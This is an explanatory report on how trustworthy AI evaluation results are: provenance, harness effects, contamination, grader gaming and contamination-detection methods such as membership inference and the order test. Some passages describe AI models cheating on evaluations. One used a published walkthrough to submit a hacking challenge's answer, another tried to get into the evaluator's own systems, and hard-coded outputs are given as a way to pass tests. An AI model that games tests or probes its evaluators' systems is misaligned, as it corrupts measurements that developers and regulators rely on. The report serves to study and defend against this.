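# Filtering Unverifiable Inputs from AI Evaluation Results: Provenance, Contamination and Trust

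## What an evaluation result consists of, and how its origin can be in doubt

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the model tasks, grades its outputs and publishes a result. Companies use the results to choose between models, and governments and developers use them to judge whether a model is safe to release. Most of these readers did not run the test, so they depend on the result's provenance, the record of who produced it and with which model, test, settings and data. That record often lacks detail. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests advanced models, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

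A result is unverifiable when an evaluator cannot check it with the access and records available. A score that an outsider cannot check may still be accurate, and the organisation that ran the test may be able to confirm it quickly.

### The parts of a benchmark score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions and leaves it to infer the rules and the goal (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Like any benchmark result, this one consists of seven parts. Two of them are the harness, which is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its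 answers, and the run, which is one attempt by the model at one task.

| Part | Record it leaves | What nobody can check without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, provider, reasoning setting | Whether two scores belong to the same system |
| Questions | Benchmark version, subset, list of tasks attempted | Whether some tasks dropped out |
| Harness | Code revision, prompts, tools, time and memory limits | Whether a gap between scores comes from the model or from the software around it |
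| Runs | Number of attempts, errors, and a transcript of each run (messages, tool calls, outputs, visible reasoning) | Whether the model did the task, found the answer somewhere or lost its connection |
| Scorer | Scoring code, or the instructions and log of the model that graded | Whether a pass deserved to be a pass |
| Aggregation | Score for each task, and the formula | Whether the headline figure follows from the task scores |
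| Published number | Who ran the test, when, and a link to the records above | Who stands behind the figure, and for which conditions |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends much the same list in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says evaluators should keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that grades it, and should record the model version, provider, code revision and settings, since the logs may be impossible to interpret later without these details. Common software already records some of this information. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs the task, the model, the generation settings and every sample's input, output, target and score, according to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*.

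Differences in harness account for some of the largest gaps between scores. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still reached 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Both the 62.7% and the 99.9% are real measurements, but the 99.9% circulated in a misleading comparison with the 7.8% that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage printed that comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed. In an older case, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B received both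 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, because two groups had used different harnesses.

Even the model version can be in doubt, because a model's name does not fully identify the system that answered the questions. Many evaluators reach a model through a company that hosts it, and hosts differ. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes one host that never received the correct reasoning setting for an open model, so the model performed identically at all three reasoning levels. A score labelled "high reasoning" from that host would have been mislabelled, and no one reading it could have known. Batzner and colleagues, who gathered published results for some 22,000 models into one database, found the hosting platform missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows.

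An evaluation result can also leave out some of the test's questions. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Depending on how a model would have done on the other 23, its score on the full test could fall anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide. Readers can calculate that range only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it ran.

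Repeated runs matter because scores vary from run to run. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (a setting for randomness) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%. Repeats with an unchanged setup varied about as much. Chance alone would produce roughly this much variation, since the standard error of one pass is about three points at 77% accuracy on 198 questions. The score also depends on how attempts are combined. A model that solves each task half the time has a mean score of 50%, but it scores 97% if a task counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds. Without the formula, a reader cannot tell whether a high score means the model usually succeeds or only that it succeeds at least once in several attempts.

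Headline scores omit most of this information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) traced the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to one split of a 500-problem subset, MATH-500, as reported by a single outside organisation. Across more than 100,000 published results, they found that at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second measurement to compare it with.

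### Three kinds of input

Benchmark scores, such as Astra's 62.7%, are the most common input whose origin can be in doubt. The other two inputs leave different traces.

A red-team finding is a report that someone probing a system for weaknesses got it to do something it should not do. It usually rests on one or a few episodes, whereas a benchmark score rests on hundreds of runs. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from UK AISI, describes a model that was given a cyber task that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. This happened in a capability test rather than a deliberate attack on the model, but it poses the problem typical of red-team findings. It happened once, inside one organisation, and its meaning depends on details of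 the setup that an outside reader may never see.

Claims about training data are a developer's statements about what its model learned from, for example that it searched the data for a benchmark's questions and found none. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state whether they tested for such overlap and to summarise what they found. The evidence for such a claim is in a dataset that outsiders can seldom inspect, so a reader who wants to check it needs access to the data or an indirect test on the model.

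### Contamination and grader gaming

Training contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that the evaluator wanted it to work out. Run-time contamination occurs when the model gains access during the test to answers or other information that the evaluator intended to withhold. For example, it may find a published solution on the web or a file containing the answer in its working directory.

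CAISI calls leaks at test time "solution contamination" and stresses that they can occur even when the test is newer than the model. If a developer finished training a model in March and someone wrote the questions in June, the questions cannot have been in the training data. But an agent with a web browser can still look up a solution that a person posted in July. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the questions from developers also guards against training contamination, but a stray answer file in the test environment would still be a hazard.

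Grader gaming means getting a high score from the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. It is possible because the scorer can check only a stand-in for what the evaluator cares about. On a coding task, for example, the evaluator wants a working fix, but the scorer checks whether certain tests pass, so a program with the expected outputs hard-coded will pass without fixing anything. The weakness here is in the scoring rule, since the model has seen no leaked answer.

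CAISI groups run-time contamination and grader gaming together as evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the overview of CAISI's work on the subject, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* states that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent rather than the model's, so a model can cheat without understanding that it is doing something wrong. UK AISI defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules, which includes failed attempts. The same transcript can therefore count as cheating under one definition and not the other. If a model tries a forbidden shortcut, fails, and then solves the task honestly, it has cheated by UK AISI's definition but not by CAISI's, because its score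 is still a fair measure of its skill.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

People call a result "unreliable" when it is false or contaminated, when they cannot verify it, or when it measures something other than what they wanted to know. These faults can overlap, but they need different remedies.

A false result misstates what happened or what the model did. Batzner and colleagues re-ran tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, and compared the new answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official record for Pythia, an open model, contained only empty answers and a score of zero. The new runs produced actual answers and scored low, but above zero. A fault in serving the model had been recorded as a lack of ability. The false score had good provenance, and the stored answers revealed the error.

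An evaluation result can be contaminated even when its count of correct answers is accurate. CAISI discovered in its own logs that GPT-5 had found a published walkthrough for a hacking challenge and submitted the secret string from it. The scorer was right to mark the answer correct, but we can't infer skill at hacking from that answer.

UK AISI states that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. The institute hedges this claim carefully, and nothing about it suggests that it is wrong. But readers without the transcripts cannot verify the claim by repeating the review, so they have to rely on the institute's methods and reputation.

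Even a verified score can measure something other than what a reader assumes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which models carry out tasks on a computer. Engineers kept the model, harness and tasks constant and changed only the available memory and processing power. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and score differences stayed within noise. Beyond that point, the model could succeed with heavy methods, such as installing large software packages, that would have failed under tight limits. All of these scores are verifiable, but someone who reads the unlimited score as a measure of efficient programming has misunderstood it, and more documentation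 would help only by revealing the mismatch.

### What an evaluator can do, and the two ways to go wrong

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers flag ten of the passes because the transcripts show the model reading a solution online. The evaluator can exclude the ten tasks, which leaves 50 passes out of 90, or 56%. Scoring them as failures gives 50%, and rerunning them with the online solutions blocked gives between 50% and 60%. The evaluator can also report the original 60% with a warning, or discount it, which means keeping the number but giving it less weight in a decision. The evaluator can correct a result when they know both the fault and the right value, as when a scorer rejected valid answers.

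These choices involve assumptions about what the model would have done without the leak. Evaluators who exclude the flagged tasks treat them as if they were no harder or easier than the rest. Evaluators who mark them as failed assume either that the model could not have solved them honestly or that it should lose the points for breaking the rules. Re-running the tasks replaces the assumption with a measurement but takes more time and computing.

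How evaluators handle a faulty result depends on the fault. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding affected samples by hand when violations are rare, and having the scorer fail them automatically when violations are common. Batzner and colleagues attach corrections and retractions to the accepted records in their database and never overwrite the records themselves. For coding tests in which the model acts as an agent, Anthropic recommends that readers be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points until they know that the setups match. Sometimes the problem is too widespread for a simple repair. UK AISI cites an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the research organisation METR as one that cheating significantly affected.

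Whichever response an evaluator prefers, it can admit bad evidence or discard good evidence. A detector's sensitivity is the share of truly contaminated or rule-breaking cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags. If ten of 1,000 runs are contaminated, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would catch nine of them and also flag about 20 clean runs. An evaluator who discards every flagged run would remove roughly two good runs for every bad one and still keep one bad run.

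Which of these errors is worse depends on how the result will be used. In a ranking of coding models, an inflated score causes most of the harm because it moves the wrong model up. In a test for dangerous abilities, throwing out a genuine success could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

Strict documentation requirements can discard far more results than a detector does. Judging by the figures from Reuel and colleagues, an evaluator who refused every result that lacked a basic setting would keep only 3.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their data. Batzner and colleagues therefore accept incomplete records and mark what is missing. They also kept both of LLaMA 65B's scores, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid entries, because recording the harness used for each one resolved the contradiction between them.

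## Testing whether a model was trained on the test questions

An evaluator who suspects training contamination can look for the test questions in the training data, or for traces of them in the model's behaviour. The choice depends mostly on what the evaluator can access. Developers can search their own data. Anyone can download an open-weight model and see the probability it assigns to each word of a text, but many commercial services return only the finished answer.

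### Searching the training data

An overlap search looks for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens (words or parts of words). Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *OLMo-Detect*. They take every 13-token sequence in a text, look it up in an index of the training data, and calculate the share of sequences that occur there. They accept a text as unseen only if that share is below 20%. MIMIR, an older collection of seen and unseen texts, used a threshold of 80%.

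Small edits have a large effect on this measure. A 30-token question contains 18 sequences of 13 consecutive tokens. Suppose the training data contain a copy in which only the 15th token differs. Thirteen of the 18 sequences include that token and no longer match, so the overlap drops to 28%. The question is still flagged under the 20% rule but counts as unseen under the 80% rule. If the copy differs at the 10th and 20th tokens instead, no sequence matches and the overlap is zero.

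A paraphrase changes far more than two words, and a translation changes nearly all of them. According to a post on the blog tianpan.co (2026), a small Llama model matched GPT-4 on three benchmarks after training on paraphrased test questions that n-gram filters had missed. This account is second-hand, but the result would be expected from the arithmetic.

Fuzzy matching can find copies despite small edits. One common technique, locality-sensitive hashing, gives similar files similar fingerprints, so a search can find near-copies as well as exact ones. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* to find code files that a model had not seen even in slightly altered form. But fuzzy matching still compares only the surface of the text, so it will usually miss a thorough rewrite or a translation.

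Overlap searches also raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test that uses passages from Wikipedia. Most large training corpora include Wikipedia, so a search reports overlap even if the questions and answers are absent. A developer who excludes a benchmark's official file may still train on copies of it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, which later end up in training data.

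### Membership inference

An evaluator without access to the training data has to infer from the model whether it was trained on the test questions. Membership inference scores each text for how likely it is to have been in the training data, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on training texts, so a low loss suggests exposure, but it may only mean that the text is predictable. Several methods try to correct for this. The zlib method divides the loss by the text's compressed size, which is small for repetitive text. Min-K% uses only the tokens the model gave the lowest probabilities, on the assumption that a model can predict the easier tokens even in text it hasn't seen.

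Shi and colleagues compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training data. They matched seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where they could, for quality and date, so that a method could not succeed just by recognising the kind of text. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best methods averaged 0.68, including zlib, one of the simplest. Curated mathematics problems were easier to detect than other material, which is mildly encouraging for mathematics benchmarks.

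An AUC of 0.68 is too low for judging whether a model has seen a particular question. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC and a false positive rate of 5% identifies only about 16% of seen texts.

Earlier studies often reported better results, but many compared old text with new. In WikiMIA, a widely used test collection, the seen texts date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from after 2023. A method can separate the two using differences in date and topic, without measuring what the model memorized. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, checked for this problem in one of their own experiments, where the seen and unseen texts came from different sources. A classifier that used only the texts, not the model, reached an AUC of 0.95. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their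 seen and unseen texts, the AUC of existing methods changed by as much as 0.42.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference methods frequently flag unseen texts that closely resemble a training text. This matters for benchmarks because many of their questions are variations on a standard exercise. The strongest methods reduce these errors by training reference models for comparison, but outside auditors can rarely do this. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), auditors usually have one deployed model to query and no means of training another.

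The Poisoned Chalice competition, held in 2026 alongside a software engineering conference, asked contestants to tell which source code files a model had trained on, a task called membership inference. Contestants could inspect the model's internal workings as well as its probabilities. They developed their methods on two sizes of StarCoder2, an open code model. The organisers then ran the entries on files the contestants had not seen and on a second model, Mellum, which they had kept back. To remove easy cases, they trained a classifier to separate training files from other files by their words alone, and kept only the files it misclassified. This prevents contestants from winning by matching keywords, but it may also make the contest harder than an audit of ordinary files.

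Two teams entered. The winning method, SERSEM, examines the model's internal activations and gives more weight to the parts of a program that vary between authors, such as comments, long variable names and "TODO" notes, than to boilerplate. It reached an AUC of 0.773 on the smaller StarCoder2 model and 0.753 on Mellum. The other entry scored 0.66 in its team's own tests but only 0.591 on StarCoder2 in the final, about the same as the organisers' simple baselines. SERSEM's result on a model its designers had never worked with is the most promising one here. However, the method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most commercial systems. Katzy and colleagues add that being nearly certain about flagged files requires a threshold so high that most exposed files go unflagged.

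### The order test

Oren and colleagues designed a test that avoids the search for comparable unseen text. Benchmark authors usually publish their questions in a file, in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. A model that never trained on it should have no preference for the published order. The test has four steps:

1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log-probability that the model gives to the whole sequence.
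2. Shuffle the questions and compute the log-probability again. Repeat this for, say, 99 different shuffles.
3. Count the shuffles that are at least as likely, according to the model, as the published order.
4. Compute p = (1 + shuffles at least as likely) / (1 + shuffles).

If none of the 99 shuffles matches the published order, p is 1/100, or 0.01, the smallest value 99 shuffles can give. If four match it, p is 0.05, and if 49 do, p is 0.50. The formula works because, for a model that never trained on the file, the published order is one of 100 interchangeable orders and has a 1% chance of coming first by luck. An evaluator who flags a benchmark only at p = 0.01 will therefore wrongly flag 1% of clean ones.

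A much smaller p-value would need a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues' second version of the test therefore cuts the file into blocks (they used 50) and shuffles the questions only within each block. For each block, the evaluator subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the original order. The evaluator then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

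To find out how sensitive the test is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text containing ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions or fewer. The block version detected all seven sets planted ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three planted once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In a follow-up with fewer copies, detection became reliable at around four copies.

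The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the questions was equally likely before the benchmark came out. This fails if the file numbers its questions, sorts them by difficulty or date, or places near-duplicates side by side. Even a model that never saw the benchmark may then assign a higher probability to the published order, because that order makes the text easier to predict. In MMLU, for example, Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of the 57 files because the test flagged them even on models that could not have trained on MMLU. Running the test on such a model is a useful check, but it cannot prove exchangeability. Benchmark authors can guarantee it by shuffling their questions at random before publication and saying that they did so.

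The test found little sign of contamination in four well-known open models. The lowest p-value outside MMLU was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, and Oren and colleagues caution that this is borderline given how many combinations they tried. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same approach at a significance level of 0.001 and reported contamination for every open model it tested except the base version of Gemma. Some of those models may well have trained on the files, but one of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, and if the file keeps them together, the order is not exchangeable.

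The test can also miss real contamination. It detects a file that the model was trained on in its original order, so it will miss questions that reached the training data one at a time from forums or in a shuffled copy.

### Dataset inference and CoDeC

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024, combines weak evidence from many questions. A membership score may provide almost no evidence about a single question, but a small average difference across a thousand questions can be statistically significant. The evaluator needs a validation set of similar questions that the model has certainly not trained on. Using part of the data, the evaluator learns which combination of membership scores best separates the suspect questions from the validation set, then runs a significance test on the remaining data to check whether the difference appears there too. The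 result indicates exposure only if the two sets differ in no other way. If one set is harder or was written by different people, the test may detect that difference instead.

Such a validation set is often hard to find. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, a later variant, creates a synthetic one by training a text generator on the suspect data and using its output as the unseen text in the comparison.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no validation set, called Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC). It computes the log-probability of each question twice, once alone and once after another question from the same dataset. The added question usually makes an unfamiliar kind of question easier to predict. If the model trained on the dataset, the added question helps little and can disrupt the memorised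 sequence, so the probability tends to fall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions whose probability falls.

Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the researchers also advise comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. In their main experiment, CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. They acknowledge that a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training data, since training on closely related text also raises the score.

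### How these methods perform on real benchmarks

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested all three methods on 25 models for which the right answer was known. The models had up to 27 billion parameters and included OLMo 2, the older Pythia family, and specialised medical and Polish models. Many benchmarks have a training split that developers may train on and a test split that they should not. The study tested whether each method could identify which splits a model had trained on. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

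| Method | Correct results | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Flagged unseen questions that merely differed from the validation set |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Had too little text to train a convincing generator |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Gave similar scores to seen and unseen splits of one dataset |

Even these figures sometimes make the methods look better than they are. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the models had trained on only one of the six splits, the training split of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Answering "not trained on" every time would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, while LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in nine.

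LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, with 28 correct results out of 32, because the seen and unseen texts came from the same collections. On OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, at all three model sizes, probably because those splits differ in style or difficulty from the test splits used as validation sets. It also failed to detect that seven medical models had been trained on a set of medical licensing questions.

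When Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trained its generator on only 2,000 samples, a simple classifier could easily tell the generated text from real text, and the method got 12 of 32 Pythia cases right, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. It got 23 right with a generator trained on nearly the full collections, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

CoDeC's 49% and its AUC of 99.9% come from different kinds of comparison. Zawalski and colleagues compared whole datasets that a model had trained on with recent, unrelated ones, while *The Reliability Gap* compared two halves of the same dataset. Zawalski and colleagues also noticed that a model fine-tuned on part of MMLU got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had never seen. So CoDeC can suggest that a model has specialised in a certain type of question, but it can't distinguish a developer who trained on the permitted split from one who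 trained on the test.

*The Reliability Gap* used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might have improved the results. It also applied the methods to commercial developers' open-weight models with undisclosed training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every model family except Google's Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training split, and the paper concluded that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on it. That inference is weak because the same method often missed known exposure in the medical models.

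### When only the model's text is available

An evaluator who cannot see the probabilities a model assigns to text can still use a completion test, which gives the model the first half of a benchmark question and compares its continuation with the real second half. The evaluator can check for an exact match or have a second model judge how close the two are. Oren and colleagues object that such tests have no guaranteed false positive rate and work only when memorisation is strong enough to show in the output.

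How much a match proves depends on the text. A model that reproduces a long, idiosyncratic word problem was almost certainly trained on it. A match on a short, formulaic question means little, and a match on a famous passage may only show that the model was trained on the passage from another source. Failure to recite a question is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Training on a question can improve a model's answer even if the model can't repeat the question, and some services train their models to refuse requests to recite text.

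A canary string is a long random identifier that benchmark creators put in every file so that model developers can find the files and keep them out of training data. If a model can complete the identifier, its training data included some document that contained it. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can run a more sensitive test by checking whether the model gives the real identifier a higher probability than random alternatives. The best-known canary belongs to BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Another post on tianpan.co (2026) notes that a developer can defeat the check by deleting the string from the training data, but argues that most contamination is accidental and that canaries catch it. That seems too optimistic, because people who paste a question into a forum rarely copy the identifier with it, so canaries can miss accidental contamination too. A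 positive result also doesn't prove that the model saw the test questions, because web pages about a benchmark sometimes quote its canary.

### What a positive or negative result can prove

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that ordinary membership inference can never establish that a model trained on a given text. They focus on copyright lawsuits, but the argument also applies to benchmarks. A convincing accuser must show that the test has a low false positive rate, which here is the probability that it would flag this text in a model that had not trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the same model many times without the text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford the computing.

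Zhang and colleagues find fault with each substitute that researchers have tried. The most common is to run the test on texts written after the model's training ended. These texts differ from the suspect ones in date and topic, and the method averages over many texts when it should average over many possible models. Suppose that models never trained on question A still give it a low loss half the time, through some accident of training, but always give other unseen questions a high loss. The test would appear never to err when checked on those other questions, even though it is wrong half the time on question A. Choosing comparison texts that more closely resemble the suspect ones reduces the bias, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the resulting test has little sensitivity and few applications.

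Another substitute is to compare published material with similar material that its author held back. However, if people discuss the published questions online, a model can learn about them from those discussions without training on the benchmark file. This objection is serious in a copyright case, where the court wants to know whether the model was trained on one particular document. It matters less to an evaluator, because the result is contaminated whichever page the answers came from.

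Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof, including long verbatim recitation, a watermark that the owner placed in the text before publishing it, and a randomly chosen canary. Suppose a publisher attaches a random nine-digit number to an article as a canary, and a model counts as having trained on the article if the right number is among the ten it rates most likely. There are a billion such numbers, so the chance of falsely accusing a model that never trained on the article is at most ten in a billion. The same reasoning applies to the order test when the benchmark's creators shuffled their questions, because the published order is then a random draw from a vast number of possible orders.

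In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) present an add-on for existing membership inference methods that, they say, guarantees a limit on the expected share of false alarms among the flagged texts. An evaluator could use it to decide which of 1,000 questions to leave out of a score, where a few mistakes are tolerable. It is less useful for showing that a developer trained on one particular text. If the texts used for calibration differ from the suspect ones, the original objection still applies.

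Shihab and colleagues are more concerned with negative results. A test may find no evidence because the benchmark is clean, or because the test could not have detected the contamination. They give a formula for the smallest exposed share of a benchmark that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at a false positive rate of 5%:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. With 1,000 questions and a gap of half a standard deviation, the smallest detectable share of seen questions is about 16%. An evaluator could report "no evidence of contamination" in good faith even if more than 100 of the questions were in the training data.

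The formula overestimated the chance of detection for small samples. In nine experiments, the sample sizes it recommended should have given an 80% chance of detection, but the actual chance ranged from 1% to 74%. Simulating the whole test in advance gave more dependable plans. Both approaches require matched sets of seen and unseen questions, which Shihab and colleagues concede outsiders generally cannot get for a closed model.

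Detection also depends on the form of the exposure. Shihab and colleagues gave a small Pythia model extra training on SQuAD questions, with four copies of each, and measured how far the exposed questions stood out from unexposed ones. The gap was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, and 0.44 for copies with scrambled word order. Training on the answers alone left no measurable trace. So probability-based tests can detect paraphrases that an n-gram search would miss, at least in this one small model, but they might miss a leaked answer key entirely.

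### How much exposure raises a score

A model can train on a question and gain nothing from it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the gain by training models from scratch with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks scattered through the training data. Some questions appeared four times and others up to 144 times. They kept 10,000 further questions out of the data for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla" after the model that popularised it. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

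| Model size (parameters) | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added six points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the largest. From these results, Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as three points. In experiments by Oren and colleagues, the order test could not detect a single copy. The two groups planted their questions differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that contamination too slight to detect could still change which of two closely ranked models scores higher.

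Training on test questions raises a model's score less the longer the model is trained, and developers now train most models well past the Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size. With 12 copies of each question in the training data, the smallest model gained 18 points at twice the ratio and nothing measurable at 15 times the ratio. To see why, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early and then continued training on clean data. After further training equal to five times the Chinchilla amount, the gain had vanished even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

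The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a larger model. Inserting four copies of the benchmark questions partway through its training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about two points.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same benchmark questions and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant after the same amount of further training. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty from the start. If so, the two studies agree.

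These findings weaken the case for rejecting a score merely because some test questions appeared in a huge training corpus. They are less reassuring about questions that enter late, because many developers finish training with smaller, curated datasets, and there may be too little training afterwards to erase what the model learned from them. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions that recurred throughout training, as those from a popular benchmark copied across the web might.

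An evaluator can estimate the inflation in a finished model's score by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K and found that accuracy on the new questions was up to 13% lower for some model families, including Mistral. This comparison measures what the evaluator cares about, even if no test can detect the exposure. However, the new questions may be harder, which would also lower the score.

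*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well models located the relevant files in benchmark tasks for AI agents and in matched public tasks outside the benchmark. The models did better on the benchmark tasks in every main comparison, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no difference. The study concludes that even a clear gap would not identify training contamination as the cause.

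## Checking what developers say about their training data

A developer can search its own training data, so its account of what went into a model could answer questions that outside tests leave open. Such accounts usually include one or more of four claims: a cut-off date, a list of sources, a statement that the developer removed the test questions, and a statement that it did not train on a particular benchmark. These claims are usually far easier to refute than to confirm. A single training document containing a test question refutes "we removed the test set". Confirming that statement requires searching everything the model trained on and showing that the search left nothing out.

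### Cut-off dates and lists of sources

Developers often publish a system card, a report on a model's training and test results, when they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a cut-off of May 2025, but this covers only publicly available information from the internet. Anthropic also lists private data from third parties, data from contractors and labelling services, data from users who opted in, and data it generated itself, but gives no dates for these. A test question written in August 2025 could therefore have reached the model through a contractor even if the stated cut-off is accurate.

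An evaluator can test a stated cut-off date by asking the model about later events with web access turned off. If the model reliably knows the details, some of its training data must be from after that date. If it doesn't, that proves little, because the web contains relatively little text about an event in the first months after it happens. To confirm the date, the evaluator would need a dated inventory of every dataset, including those used in the last stages of training.

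Even an accurate cut-off rules out training only on questions that appeared after it. The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that many developers use as a benchmark, took place in February. People had about three months to post the questions and solutions online before Anthropic's cut-off.

Developers often describe their data sources too broadly for anyone to prove the description wrong. OpenAI describes the training data of GPT-5 as "diverse datasets", and Anthropic's five categories are only somewhat more specific. Almost every published benchmark counts as publicly available information from the internet, so finding one in the training data would not contradict a list that includes that category. If a list names particular datasets and versions, outsiders can download the public ones and search them for test questions, although they still won't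 know which documents the developer filtered out before training.

### "We removed the test set"

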